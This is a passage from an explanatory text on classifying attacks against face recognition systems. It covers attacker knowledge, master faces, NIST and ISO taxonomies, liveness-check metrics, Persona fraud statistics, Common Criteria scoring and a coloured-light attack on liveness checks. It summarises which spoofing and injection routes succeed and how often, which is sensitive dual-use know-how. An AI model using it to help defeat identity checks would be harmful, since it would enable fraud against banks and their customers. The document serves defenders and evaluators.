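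An appendix to *FACESEC* allows a fairer comparison by testing an attacker who knows ArcFace50's training set but uses only one surrogate, with the wrong architecture. PGD then succeeds 55% of the time, compared with 90% for the ensemble. When the attacker instead knows the architecture but not the training set, and also uses one surrogate, PGD succeeds 81% of the time. Comparing an ensemble with a single surrogate therefore understates the value of knowing the architecture in this case, and correcting for this strengthens the finding.

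Other features of the closed-set test have the opposite effect. The team took public, pretrained networks and trained them further on the 100 people. A surrogate with the target's architecture probably started from the same weights, so the attacker knew much more than the architecture. Attackers who didn't know the training set still trained their surrogates on other photographs of the same 100 people, so they had little more to gain from the real training photographs.

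The open-set tests avoid some of these problems. Two FaceNet models with the same architecture but different training sets were highly vulnerable to each other's attacks, and PGD transferred from one to the other 94% of the time. Among the three ArcFace models, which share a training set but differ in architecture, the rate was only about 50%. This again suggests that sharing an architecture matters more for transfer than sharing a training set. However, the comparison also involves different targets, and FaceNet was often the easiest of the five to fool.

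Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) provide more evidence from outside face recognition. In *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, they varied the source of the surrogate's training images, its architecture and the balance between classes in its training data. Each property either matched the target or didn't, which gives eight cases. They trained 72 image classifiers on tasks such as telling cats from dogs, and ran 12,960 tests. Each optimised attack used a single surrogate in every case, so the method stayed the same as the attacker's knowledge varied. The attacks worked much better in the four cases where the architectures matched, and almost failed in the other four. But the networks may again have shared starting weights, because this team also fine-tuned standard models.

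*FACESEC* also concludes that open-set systems are more vulnerable than closed-set ones, which is harder to accept. For attackers who know nothing about the target system, the worn items transferred better to the two open-set systems in the main comparison. The success rate of glasses against VGGFace rose from 0.23 to 0.79. But PGD did worse, falling from 0.40 to 0.26 on VGGFace and from 0.83 to 0.55 on FaceNet. The test photographs, the surrogates' training data and the decision rule also differed between the closed-set and open-set tests.

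The open-set test used only 100 photographs, like the closed-set one. This is enough to distinguish 0.92 from 0.01, but not to rank attacks that score 0.54 and 0.62. An attack that fails on all 100 could still have a true success rate of about 3%, which would matter at a busy border. The team also calculated success as 1 minus accuracy, so a photograph that the system would have misidentified even without the attack counts as a successful dodge.

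The team drew the glasses, stickers and masks onto image files instead of having people wear them, and calls the attacks "physically realizable" for this reason. It argues that the results give a lower bound on robustness to physical attacks, because an attacker who edits files has more freedom than one who has to print something. A good result can therefore reassure a system's owner, but it doesn't show how often real glasses would work.

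### Nine goals instead of two

FACESEC allows the attacker two goals, but a real attacker may want to match some people while avoiding others. Nazari, Branco and Jourdan (2023), in *Generalized Attacks on Face Verification Systems*, describe the attacker's goal with two lists: the MatchSet, which contains the people the attacker wants to be taken for, and the DodgeSet, which contains the people the attacker must not be taken for. The attacker produces one or more images that together match as many people as possible in the MatchSet and as few as possible in the DodgeSet. They call this a DodgePersonation attack.

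Each list can contain nobody, one person or several people, which gives nine cases. The examples in the table mostly follow the paper's own.

| | Dodge nobody | Dodge one person | Dodge several people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match nobody | Any face will do | Someone hides from a social network's face search | A fugitive avoids resembling any wanted person |
| Match one person | A thief unlocks a victim's phone | A fugitive applies for a licence as someone else | A fugitive does the same and also avoids resembling other wanted people |
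| Match several people | An intruder doesn't know which employees have access | The same intruder must also avoid being recognised | An intruder enters a site that admits staff and reports wanted people to the police |

In one case reported in the news, a company allegedly used face recognition to keep a lawyer out of its venues because the lawyer's firm was suing it. The lawyer would want to avoid matching anyone's photograph, including their own and those of colleagues whom the company might also have banned.

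The split matters because, as the first section showed, one image can match both the victim and the attacker. A test that records only impersonation would count this as a success, even if the system also raised an alarm about the attacker. (The paper's formal definition requires at least one person in the MatchSet, which rules out the first row of its own taxonomy. Dropping the requirement fixes this.)

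Nazari and colleagues found that the two aims conflict when the lists are long. With 2,500 people on each list, ten images matched 51% of the people they were meant to match, but also 43% of those they were meant to dodge. When the team required a wider margin in a smaller test, the images matched only 3% of the people they were meant to dodge, down from 30%, but also fewer of those they were meant to match, 42% instead of 55%.

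Averages like these can be misleading when a single alarm would make the attack fail. With ten people on each list, the images matched everyone in the MatchSet and, on average, one of the ten people in the DodgeSet. If that person is on a watchlist, the attack has failed. A red team testing such a case should also report how often the images match no one in the DodgeSet.

### Master faces

A master face is one face that matches many people. In the DodgePersonation taxonomy, it falls under matching several people and dodging nobody. *Master Face Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (Nguyen, Marcel and colleagues, 2021) treats it as a special kind of "wolf sample", an older term for any input that a biometric system accepts as several users. The attacker doesn't need a photograph of the victim, or even to know who the victim is.

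A master face is one image that works against many victims, whereas a batch attack in FACESEC uses one mask design that works for many wearers.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that master faces exist because networks spread people unevenly through the embedding space. A face in a crowded region lies close to many others. A rough calculation supports this. Nazari and colleagues used a distance threshold of 1.055, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.44 for embeddings of length 1, since the squared distance equals 2 − 2cos. If all the people in a database had embeddings at right angles to each other, the squares of one image's cosines with these embeddings would add up to at most 1. Each match would contribute at least 0.44², or about 0.2, so one image could match at most five people, and nine images could match at most 45.

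Nazari and colleagues slightly altered one photograph of Albert Einstein to make nine images that look the same to a casual observer. The nine images matched 58.5% of the 5,749 people in Labeled Faces in the Wild, a public collection of photographs, or about 3,360 people. A second photograph of Einstein gave 57.3%. The previous best result with nine images was 43.8%, from a method that didn't let its inventors choose whose face the images showed.

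These results are far above the zero-effort baseline. At the nominal FMR of 1 in 1,000, nine ordinary faces would match at most about 0.9% of the people. But the team set the threshold using only 1,100 pairs of different people, and at that FMR only about one of those pairs should match. The true FMR could easily be several times higher, and ordinary faces would then match more people too.

The images also worked on people the attacker hadn't used to make them. In a separate test, ten images matched 60% of the 2,500 people used to make them and 57% of 2,500 others. However, the attack was white-box, and the team tested it only with image files on one network, FaceNet. The results show that such faces exist for a network the attacker can inspect, but they don't show whether the faces would unlock a stranger's phone.

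### Where these schemes fit in NIST's taxonomy

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out NIST's current taxonomy of attacks on AI in general. It classifies attacks by the type of AI system and the stage at which the attack happens, as well as by the attacker's properties. FACESEC and DodgePersonation cover only a small part of this taxonomy. They deal with attacks on deployed predictive systems, which classify inputs instead of generating content. The attacker aims to violate the system's integrity, which means making it give wrong answers.

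NIST classifies such attacks as evasion, whether the attacker wants to dodge or to impersonate. A red team that recorded only the NIST class would therefore merge two goals whose success rates differed by 69 percentage points in the ArcFace18 example.

FACESEC and NIST's taxonomy also define "capability" differently. In FACESEC, it means how many faces one alteration has to work for. In NIST's taxonomy, it means what the attacker controls, which is divided into six kinds: training data, labels, the model, its source code, test data and query access. Every attack in FACESEC involves control of test data, which here means the image that reaches the network. Attackers who know only the architecture or only the training set count as grey-box.

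The wider taxonomy includes several threats that FACESEC leaves out, so a red team that tested every combination in FACESEC would still miss them. An attacker who controls some of the training photographs can plant a backdoor, which makes the trained network give a wrong answer whenever a certain pattern appears. Other attackers try to recover training data from the network, or to slow it down until it becomes useless.

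### Liveness checks and simple fraud

Critics object that this way of classifying attacks leaves out most of what happens in practice. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues note in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* that researchers often study models in isolation, although in practice models are parts of larger pipelines. For example, neither FACESEC nor the DodgePersonation tests include a liveness check. Nguyen and colleagues tested their master faces both in print and on a laptop screen, and the faces generally still matched several people, but none of the systems had presentation attack detection.

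Leaving out the liveness check can reverse a ranking of attacks. Suppose a printed photo of the victim matches 98% of the time once it reaches the recognition network, while adversarial glasses match 10% of the time. On these rates alone, the photo looks far more dangerous. But if a liveness check passes 5% of printed photos and 90% of people wearing the glasses, since the wearer is a live person, the photo succeeds 0.05 × 0.98 = 4.9% of the time and the glasses succeed 0.90 × 0.10 = 9% of the time.

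The critics also doubt that real attackers behave like those in the laboratory. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that real attackers mostly use simple tactics. In one case, they found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 inputs that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used methods such as cropping and blurring, with no sign of optimisation. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) adds that many supposedly real-world attacks were carried out by academics without malicious intent, and that defenders can often reduce the risk with existing measures outside machine learning.

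Simple edits that need no model, such as adding noise or a black square, can beat optimised attacks. Alecci and colleagues found that they did better in 24% to 30% of comparisons, depending on the task, and mostly when the attacker's model had a different architecture from the target's. An outsider attacking a commercial product is often in that position.

People also use simple fraud against face recognition, and NIST's report includes some examples. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks for US unemployment benefits. People wore masks, used deepfakes or showed pictures of someone else. Prosecutors said a man in New Jersey later wore various wigs to get fake driving licences past the service, as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

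Vassilev and colleagues defend the approach by explaining that white-box tests are meant to measure a system against the worst possible attacker and to evaluate defences. They can point to a long record of defences that looked good against weak attacks but failed against strong ones, including 13 that a single research team defeated. Their taxonomy also covers simple fraud, since they count the ID.me cases as evasion. They say conventional attacks on the computers that run the AI belong in cybersecurity taxonomies.

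The argument about worst cases is convincing for a developer choosing between two defences, but the argument about simple fraud is weaker. NIST's taxonomy can include the 80,000 attempts, but it barely distinguishes between them. Most of the people who made them probably knew nothing about the network, so nearly all the attempts would count as black-box evasion. The attacker's knowledge, which made a large difference in FACESEC, would hardly vary. It is more useful for ID.me to distinguish between masks, deepfakes and pictures of someone else, because different checks have to catch them.

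## Classifying attacks by where they enter the system

Specialists in biometric security, which protects systems that recognise faces, fingerprints and other bodily traits, usually classify attacks by the part of the system they target, because owners buy and repair those parts separately. A bank that opens accounts by selfie might get its liveness check from one company and its recognition network from another, write its own app, and keep its customers' templates in a database run by its IT department. When a fraudster gets through, the bank needs to know which part failed and who can fix it.

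Suppose a fraudster has a video of a customer. If they play it on a laptop in front of the phone's camera, the liveness check should detect the screen, and if it doesn't, its vendor has to improve it. They could also feed the video directly into the app. There is then no screen to detect, so the app's developers have to stop it from accepting fake cameras. The attacker's goal and knowledge are the same in both cases, so a taxonomy based on the attacker could group together two faults that different people have to fix.

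Whether an attack works can also depend on where it enters the system. *X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026) describes a test of age checks on adult websites in Europe, where ten of 15 providers could estimate a visitor's age from a selfie. The researchers got past five of the ten by showing the camera a second screen. They got past nine by running the check in an emulator, a program that imitates a phone, and supplying false camera input. At least four providers therefore stopped the screen but not the emulator, and better screen detection would not stop the emulator attack. These services estimate age instead of recognising a person, but a bank's selfie check has the same two entry points.

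### Eight points of attack

*Enhancing security and privacy in biometrics-based authentication systems*, by IBM researchers Ratha, Connell and Bolle (2001), identifies eight points where someone could attack a biometric system. Many later schemes follow this classification. The paper uses fingerprints as its example, but the points apply equally to faces. The table adds a typical fix for each point.

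| Point | Part of the system | What the attacker does | Typical repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sensor | Shows the camera a photo, screen or mask | PAD |
| 2 | Link from sensor to feature extraction | Replaces the camera's images | Check that the images come from a real camera |
| 3 | Feature extraction | Makes the software output a false embedding | Protect or replace the software |
| 4 | Link from feature extraction to matcher | Replaces the embedding | Sign the data |
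| 5 | Matcher | Makes the software output a false score | Protect the software |
| 6 | Template store | Changes, adds or steals templates | Restrict access and encrypt |
| 7 | Link from template store to matcher | Replaces the template on its way | Sign the data |
| 8 | Decision | Turns "no match" into "match" | Protect the device that acts on the decision |

An attacker at point 8 doesn't need a face, so a lower FMR or a better liveness check makes no difference. How easily attackers can reach points 3 to 8 depends largely on where the software runs. They have to break in if it runs on the bank's server, but if it runs on their own phone, they may be able to alter the app, as Citadelo's testers did by changing the memory of Innovatrics's app.

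Attacks on the inner points can do more than produce a false match. Adler (2007), in *Biometrics system security*, distinguishes them from spoofing and includes among them attacks that disable the whole system and attacks that use leaked data against another system. Stolen templates are especially troublesome because a customer can't change their face the way they would change a password. Some systems therefore store a deliberately distorted template, which the owner can cancel and replace with one distorted differently.

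International standards divide the work along similar lines. ISO/IEC 30107-1, *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection — Part 1* (2023), sets out the vocabulary for PAD and covers only attacks at the capture device (point 1). A separate standard, proposed under the title *Biometric data injection attack detection*, covers injection, which it calls a "type 2" attack. A good PAD result therefore gives a buyer little information about point 2.

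The two defences overlap, and the proposal allows a PAD system to count as a defence against injected content. If someone injects a video filmed from a screen, a liveness check may still recognise the screen, but a deepfake that goes straight into the data stream contains no such traces.

Point 2 is hard to protect when the camera belongs to the attacker. According to *Principles of Designing Robust Remote Face Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2024), the operating system and software in a remote check can't establish that a camera is genuine. One possible defense is to check the phone's motion instead of the face. In *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026), researchers recorded data from phones' motion sensors while 30 people took selfies for a commercial identity check. A handheld phone moves in a characteristic way, so a phone lying on a table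 during a supposed selfie is suspicious. The researchers used stand-ins for attacks, such as stationary phones and time-shifted recordings, so an attacker who also fakes the motion data would be a harder test.

### Enrolment and training

The eight points describe a system in operation, but an attacker can also act earlier, when a person enrols or when developers train the network.

A morph is a picture that blends the faces of two or more people so that they can share one passport. It enters the system the same way as the computer-generated picture in Chick's no-fly scenario, though that picture was meant to look like only one of the two people involved.

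At the airport, the camera captures a live face, PAD correctly passes it, and the network correctly scores it as similar to the stored picture, so a better liveness check wouldn't help. The problem should be fixed at the passport office, which could take the photograph itself or use software that looks for signs of blending.

A simple calculation gives an upper limit on how many people could share one picture. If n people's embeddings are all at right angles, the highest cosine similarity a picture can have with all of them equally is 1/√n, which is about 0.71 for two people, 0.58 for three and 0.50 for four. At a threshold of 0.54, one picture could therefore match three people but not four. A real morph would match less well, because its embedding won't lie exactly in the middle and the picture has to look like the applicant.

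When someone opens an account remotely, the reference image is often the photograph on an identity document, so a forged document can have the same effect as a false enrolment. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of attacks on document checks, also maps these attacks onto the stages of a pipeline. It mentions cases of people without technical expertise forging government documents.

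An attacker can poison the training photographs to plant a backdoor like those in the previous section. A backdoor belongs at point 3 on the 2001 diagram because it changes how the network extracts features, but the attacker may have planted it at a supplier months before the owner bought the network.

An ordinary accuracy test is unlikely to find a backdoor. Suppose a network gives a false embedding only when a person wears a certain badge. If nobody in the test photographs wears the badge, the FMR and FNMR will look normal. Adjusting the threshold won't repair the network, so the owner may have to retrain or replace it. An owner who licenses the network depends on the supplier to keep the training data clean.

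### Error rates for each kind of attack

ISO/IEC 30107-3, *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection — Part 3* (2023), sets out how to test presentation attack detection (PAD) and report the results. A presentation attack instrument is the object that an attacker presents, such as a photo or mask. Instruments made in the same way form a species.

APCER applies to one species at a time. If testers make Nₛ presentations with species s and PAD passes Aₛ of them as genuine, then

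APCERₛ = Aₛ / Nₛ.

BPCER is the share of genuine presentations that PAD rejects. Testers have to report both APCER and BPCER, because a check that rejected everyone would have a perfect APCER of 0%.

These rates describe only the PAD component. For the whole system, testers use the impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR), an updated name for what VU Security's *ISO/IEC 30107-3* calls IAPMR. It is the share of attack presentations that end in a match with the victim:

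IAPARₛ = Mₛ / Nₛ,

where Mₛ is the number that pass PAD and also match. IAPAR can't exceed APCER in a system that requires both checks.

The following example uses invented results for three instruments.

| Instrument | Presentations | Passed PAD | APCER | Also matched | IAPAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed photo | 600 | 3 | 0.5% | 3 | 0.5% |
| Screen replay | 350 | 7 | 2.0% | 7 | 2.0% |
| 3D-printed mask | 50 | 20 | 40.0% | 12 | 24.0% |
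| All together | 1,000 | 30 | 3.0% | 22 | 2.2% |

The masks pass 40% of the time, even though the average APCER is only 3%. An attacker who knows this will use a mask. If three tries were independent, the chance of at least one getting past PAD would be 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. A competing product that let through 5% of attacks with every instrument would have a worse average, but the same attacker would have only about a 14% chance of success in three tries.

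The average also depends on how many of each instrument the laboratory used. If the testers added 1,000 more printed photos and the product passed them at the same rate as before, the average would fall from 3.0% to 1.75% without any change to the product. Testers can draw a reasonable sample of genuine users from the public, but there is no comparable population of attack instruments to sample. For these reasons, under the standard, testers report each species separately. When they need one figure for a group of species, they use the highest APCER instead of the average.

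A bank that knows how often fraudsters use each instrument can use a weighted average to estimate how many attacks will get through next month, if the fraudsters don't change their methods. It shouldn't use the same average to decide whether the product is secure.

Small samples still make a separate rate imprecise. With 20 passes in 50 presentations, the true APCER for masks could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 54%. Even the lower figure would worry the bank, but 50 presentations wouldn't be enough to tell two good products apart. Testers also have to decide how to count presentations that produce no answer. If the software gave no answer for ten of the 50 mask presentations, the APCER would be 40% of all presentations but 50% of those the software processed. The 2017 edition of ISO/IEC's standard already listed separate measures for such cases, as well as for the PAD component, the capture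 device and the full system.

The 2023 edition also introduced a combined measure, RIAPAR, according to Biometric Update's *ID R&D breaks down new biometric spoof evaluation metric RIAPAR*. It adds IAPAR to the false rejection rate (FRR), the share of genuine attempts that the whole system rejects. In a worked example from ID R&D, a company that sells liveness checks, the liveness check passes four of 1,000 attacks and the matcher accepts three of those, for an IAPAR of 0.3%. Together, the two components reject 425 of 10,000 genuine attempts, for an FRR of 4.25%, so the RIAPAR is 4.55%.

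This measure shows when a product stops every attack by rejecting almost everyone. However, it counts a successful fraud and a rejected customer equally. A system that accepted 4.25% of attacks and rejected 0.3% of customers would also have a RIAPAR of 4.55%, though few banks would consider the two systems equivalent.

### NIST's comparison of liveness checks

For NIST's *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023) tested 82 PAD algorithms from 45 developers on images that the developers couldn't see. They reported results separately for nine types of attack. All nine included attempts at dodging, and five also included attempts at impersonation.

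In NIST's tests, several developers' algorithms detected printed photos, screen replays, protective face masks and flexible silicone masks well, but every algorithm had high error rates on other types of attack. A buyer could not have avoided those errors by choosing the best algorithm, and an average over all attack types would have hidden them.

The results also show that the difficulty of making an instrument is a poor guide to whether PAD will detect it. Several developers could detect both printed photos, which almost anyone can make, and silicone masks, which according to Maple and colleagues require elaborate technical and artistic skills.

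The conditions of NIST's test favoured developers in one respect, because all the attacks were public knowledge and developers could have prepared for them. The test covered only software that analyses ordinary still images and videos. Owners of products that also measure depth, use infrared light or ask the user to do something can't infer much about those products from this comparison. NIST used archived images, so it didn't test how an attacker might react to a rejection by changing the angle or the light.

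None of the 82 results covers injection, and NIST tests morph detection in a separate part of its programme, which it reported on in March 2020. Testing these separately makes sense for components, but an owner has to combine the results to judge a complete system.

### Two other maps by stage

The eight points suit an owner who wants to keep impostors out. Wenger and colleagues proposed a different classification for people who want to stay out of face-recognition databases. They start from the places where an ordinary person encounters the system and look for what that person could disrupt at each.

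| Stage | What a tool against recognition can do |
|---|---|
| Image collection | Prevent websites from being scraped, or help the person avoid cameras |
| Image processing | Stop the detector finding the face, or make the face anonymous |
| Training of the feature extractor | Poison the training photographs |
| Creation of the reference database | Alter photographs so that the system stores a misleading embedding |
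| Query matching | Alter a new photograph so that it doesn't match |

This map includes collection and training, which the 2001 diagram lacks. But it has no separate places for the links between components or for the final decision, because Wenger and colleagues assume that the person has no special access to the system and can change only their own images. PAD is also missing, which is reasonable for a street camera because passers-by don't have to prove they are present.

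The stage an attack targets determines which photographs the person has to control. Someone can alter a picture before posting it, but they have less control over pictures that friends post and almost none over government photographs. A tool that corrupts the reference database might work against a search engine built from social media but fail against the FBI's system, which uses driving-licence photographs. A high success rate in the laboratory is irrelevant if the altered pictures and the reference pictures come from different places.

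A more recent scheme, the Digital Taxonomy of Fraud, is for companies that check selfies. *Beyond ‘deepfake’* (Singal, 2026) reports that Persona and researchers from the University at Buffalo launched it in September 2026 to give the industry a common language. Persona sells identity checks, so it has an interest in how customers understand the threats, but it also sees far more attacks than most academic researchers do.

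Persona's *2026 H1 selfie fraud report* (2026) counts about 27 million selfies that failed the company's checks for fraud-related reasons. It sorts them by entry point and by whether they contain AI-generated or AI-altered content.

| Entry point | Without AI content | With AI content |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation | 17.9 million (66.2%) | 5.4 million (20.0%) |
| Injection | 2.8 million (10.3%) | 0.95 million (3.5%) |

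About 23% of the presentation attacks and 25% of the injection attacks contained AI content. How a false selfie entered the system therefore barely helps predict whether AI produced it, so a taxonomy needs to record both. Kilany and Mahfouz instead sort attacks into spoofing, adversarial perturbations and digital manipulation. Under their scheme, a deepfake shown on a laptop screen could count as spoofing because of the screen or as digital manipulation because of the face.

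Classifying attacks by entry point has a practical advantage over classifying them by content, because a system has far fewer entry points than there are ways to make a false face. Persona (2025) reported more than 50 kinds of AI-based face spoof in one year, but each must enter through the camera, the data stream or another point that the system's owner can list in advance. Coco Tang, a product architect at Persona, recommends flagging signs such as a virtual camera before analysing the face.

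Persona's counts don't show which route succeeds most often, because they include only selfies that failed its checks. Suppose the checks caught 99% of presentation attacks and 80% of injection attacks. Then about 0.24 million presentation attacks would have got through in addition to the 23.3 million in the table, and about 0.94 million injection attacks in addition to the 3.75 million. Injection would account for 14% of the attacks that Persona caught but 80% of those it missed. These detection rates are invented, and the real ones could give the opposite result.

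The figures are also based on attempts rather than attackers, so a few fraud rings could change the percentages considerably, since some launch hundreds of thousands of attacks. Persona treats every selfie in the data as fraudulent, although some must come from genuine users whom the checks rejected by mistake.

### Attacks that cross stages, and attackers' skill

A single label can be misleading when an attack enters at one stage and takes effect at another, as four of the five attacks in the next table do.

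| Attack | Where it enters | Where it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Printed photo | Camera | PAD, which takes the photo for a live person |
| Adversarial glasses | Camera | Feature extraction |
| Injected deepfake | Link after the camera | Matcher, which compares a false face |
| Morphed passport photo | Enrolment | Matcher, months or years later |
| Backdoor with a badge as its trigger | Training, then the camera | Feature extraction |

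In practice, an attack at one stage can also become an attack at another. Wenger and colleagues point out that operators often add query images to the reference database after identifying someone. US border authorities, for example, keep arrival photographs of foreign travellers as references. If a traveller fooled such a system once, the false image could become the reference for later comparisons, and the attack on one comparison would then have become an attack on the template store.

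Recording an attack's whole path solves much of this problem. The owner can stop a backdoor at any one point on its path, by keeping the training data clean, replacing the network, or making people remove the badge that triggers it. But the owner has to block every path, because an attacker needs only one. If a liveness check passes 2% of screen replays but the app accepts 30% of injected videos, halving the first figure won't hinder anyone who can inject video. A red team should therefore test each path separately and report the component where each attack could most easily have been stopped.

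The label is also a poor guide to the attacker's skill. Among the injection attacks that Persona caught, 82% used a basic virtual camera, which anyone can set up with free software and online tutorials, and the rest used more advanced techniques. Maple and colleagues likewise group fake beards, professional make-up and a computed sticker that disrupts recognition under "accessories", although these require very different skills.

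Classifying attacks by stage helps an owner decide who should repair a known fault. Its supporters can reply that it was never meant to measure skill, since the bank has to stop its app accepting false cameras whether the fraudster is a beginner or an expert, and the same developers have to do it. The label is less useful to a red team with 16 days to find a fault, because "injection" covers both a trick that takes an afternoon and an attack that could take the whole engagement.

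## Classifying attacks by effort and likely harm

A red team often finds more faults than the owner can repair at once, so the owner has to decide which to repair first. The attacker's knowledge and the entry point aren't enough to decide this. Security evaluators therefore also rate each attack by the effort needed to mount it.

Classifying attacks by effort and likely harm makes the most sense when attackers want money. Suppose, with invented figures, that a silicone mask of a bank's customer costs $2,000 and gets past the bank's checks 40% of the time, while a printed photo costs almost nothing and succeeds 3% of the time. If the average account yields $1,000, a mask brings in $400 on average, leaving the fraudster with a $1,600 loss, while a photo brings in $30. The bank should therefore expect photos, even though masks succeed far more often. If a customer has $100,000 in the account,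 however, a mask brings in $40,000 on average, far more than it costs.

In general, an attack pays when

p × V > c,

where p is the chance of success, V is what the attacker gains from a success and c is the cost of an attempt. The owner's expected loss is n × p × L, where n is the number of attempts and L is the loss from each success, including the harm to the customer. An attack success rate gives only p. Easy attacks also tend to have a large n, because more people can carry them out.

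### Scoring attack potential

Evaluators for Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, use a points system to estimate the effort behind an attack. Their manual, *CEM:2022* (2022), calls this effort "attack potential" and adds up points for five factors. The table applies these factors to the silicone mask. The points come from the manual, but the judgements about the mask are only illustrative.

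| Factor | Range of points | Silicone mask | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 (up to a day) to 19 (over six months) | Three weeks | 4 |
| Expertise | 0 (layman) to 8 (experts in several fields) | One expert | 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 (public) to 11 (closely guarded secrets) | Public | 0 |
| Access to the product | 0 (unlimited) to 10 (a month or more) | Less than a day | 1 |
| Equipment | 0 (standard) to 9 (several custom-made kinds) | Specialised | 4 |
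| Total | | | 15 |

An attack that totals 0 to 9 points is rated "Basic", 10 to 13 "Enhanced-Basic", 14 to 19 "Moderate", 20 to 24 "High" and 25 or more "Beyond High". The mask is therefore a Moderate attack. Common Criteria has five levels of vulnerability assessment, and a product fooled by this mask can still pass the lowest three. A printed photo would score about 1 point, and a product fooled by one fails at every level.

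The score depends heavily on the evaluator's assumptions. If the fraudster orders the mask from a workshop, they need no expertise or special equipment, and the total falls from 15 to 5. That makes the same mask a Basic attack, so the product fails at every level. A reviewer raises a similar point about masks in a comment on *European requirements for biometric products* (2024), a working draft from CEN, a European standards body. Under Common Criteria, evaluators should use the less demanding combination when one resource can replace another, which favours the lower score here. The manual also describes its point values as "not mathematically proven" and notes that they may need adjusting for a particular technology.

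FACESEC treats the attacker's knowledge as a category, while scoring gives it points for how hard it is to get. If a vendor uses a published network architecture, knowing it adds no points. If only certain teams inside the company know the architecture, it adds 7 points, slightly more than hiring an expert does. The system's owner can then compare a leak of the architecture with other ways of making an attack easier.

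The score doesn't include likely harm. Common Criteria treats the value of an asset as too subjective to convert into points, and accounts for it earlier, when the developer chooses which level of attacker the product has to resist. The likely harm therefore determines how much effort a successful attack must require for the product to pass. A bank and a gym could reasonably require different levels of resistance from the same product.

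It also largely leaves out the success rate. ISO/IEC 19989-3 (ISO/IEC, 2020), which adapts Common Criteria to presentation attack detection, deals with this by requiring two kinds of test. In functional tests, evaluators present standard instruments many times and calculate error rates such as APCER. In penetration tests, they make new instruments to look for weaknesses and don't calculate rates. Functional tests can reveal weaknesses but can't prove there are none. An owner may therefore have a success rate for one attack and an effort score for another, but calculating the expected loss requires both for the same attack.

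### The first attacker and the copyists

Common Criteria's table gives one total for each attack, but the first person to develop an attack usually works much harder than those who copy it. The CEN draft therefore gives separate points for identification (finding and developing the attack) and exploitation (repeating it against a product in use), then adds the two.

The draft also has factors specific to biometrics. One is access to the victim's biometric characteristic. A photograph of a face adds no points because attackers can find one online, while a characteristic they can capture only with the victim's full cooperation adds 8 points in each phase. Another is the degree of scrutiny, meaning whether anyone watches the attacker.

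The labels in CEN's draft differ from those in Common Criteria. An attack with 0 to 9 points gets no rating, "Basic" starts at 10 points, and "High" starts at 40. A buyer who reads that a product resisted a "Basic" attack needs to know which table the evaluator used.

These scores can decide whether a product passes. Under a 2025 ISO/IEC draft on injection attacks, a product fails if an attack rated at or below the level of the evaluation succeeds. If a "High" attack succeeds against a product being evaluated at the lower "Substantial" level, the product still passes, and the evaluator records the attack as a residual risk. The draft also recommends that the product reject no more than 15% of genuine users, in a test with at least 300 genuine transactions.

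A rating can also go out of date. Common Criteria notes that attackers need less expertise once someone distributes an easy-to-use tool on the internet. A pass can therefore become misleading even if the product never changes.

### A printed photo under coloured light

In *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, Cao, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tried to show how much a cheap, obvious attack could achieve. In AdvColor, the attacker shows the camera a printed photo of the victim and shines a coloured light on it so that presentation attack detection (PAD) classifies the photo as a live person. The light and a tripod cost less than $38.

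Most adversarial attacks optimise thousands of pixels, but AdvColor optimises only three numbers, the strengths of red, green and blue. The attacker needs only the PAD's decision, real or fake, and not a score. The software uses expectation over transformation, the method from the office-door example, to find the colour with the lowest average penalty. The penalty is

1 if PAD detects the photo, and λ(1 − Q) if it doesn't,

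where Q is a face-quality score between 0 and 1 and λ is a weight. The second part matters because a colour that fools PAD but ruins the picture would fail at the quality check.

The table shows the main results. A pipeline success means that the photo passed PAD and the quality check and also matched the victim.

| Test | Fooled PAD | Fooled the whole pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Research model, simulated light | 100% | 94% |
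| Research model, real print in ordinary light | 7% | not reported |
| Research model, real print in the best coloured set-up | 96% | 88% |
| Research model, best reusable colour, camera straight on | 95% | 87% |
| Research model, same colour, camera at an angle | 60% | 42% |
| Commercial model A, random colours | 10.6% | not reported |
| Commercial model B, random colours | 3.2% | not reported |

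The jump from 7% to 96% shows that coloured light can defeat a PAD model that usually detects printed photos. The 88% is harder to interpret because Cao and colleagues define it as a share of the photos that had already passed PAD and the quality check, but also call it the overall success rate. If the definition is right, the overall rate was at most about 84%.

The researchers tested their own pipeline under conditions that suited the attack. They took the pictures with their own phone, with the face filling the screen, and passed them to the software. A commercial product may require the area around the face to be visible, which would reveal the edges of the paper. Model B was also sensitive to the lighting and often rejected coloured pictures before they reached PAD. Cao and colleagues consider such obstacles outside the scope of their paper, but an operator would probably count them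 among the product's defences.

The commercial results don't show that the coloured light helped. The researchers couldn't query these models often enough to optimise the colour, so they submitted 500 photos under randomly chosen colours, and they report no success rate for ordinary light. On the research model, ordinary prints succeeded 7% of the time, which is between the two commercial rates.

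Still, a rate of 10.6% could be serious at an unattended door. An attacker with ten independent tries would have about a 67% chance of getting past PAD at least once, compared with about 29% with three tries. Limiting the number of tries may therefore help more than a modest improvement in PAD, and it takes little effort.

Finding a colour that works is harder than reusing one. In its simplest form, AdvColor needed 34 queries on average, compared with at least 189 for the other attacks in the same test. The version that allowed for real-world conditions needed 24,315, which exceeded the experiments' limit of 10,000. An attacker who reuses a known colour needs no queries but must target the same product, because two colours that worked on the first research model fooled a second one only 31.6% and 10.5% of the time.

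CEN's draft scores the effort of finding an attack separately from the effort of repeating it. Suppose an expert needs five days to find a colour that works, using public information and a product anyone can buy. The expertise adds 5 points and the time adds 3. Copying the attack takes less than an hour and no skill, so the exploitation phase adds no points. The total is 8, and an attack that scores below 10 is too easy to receive a rating.

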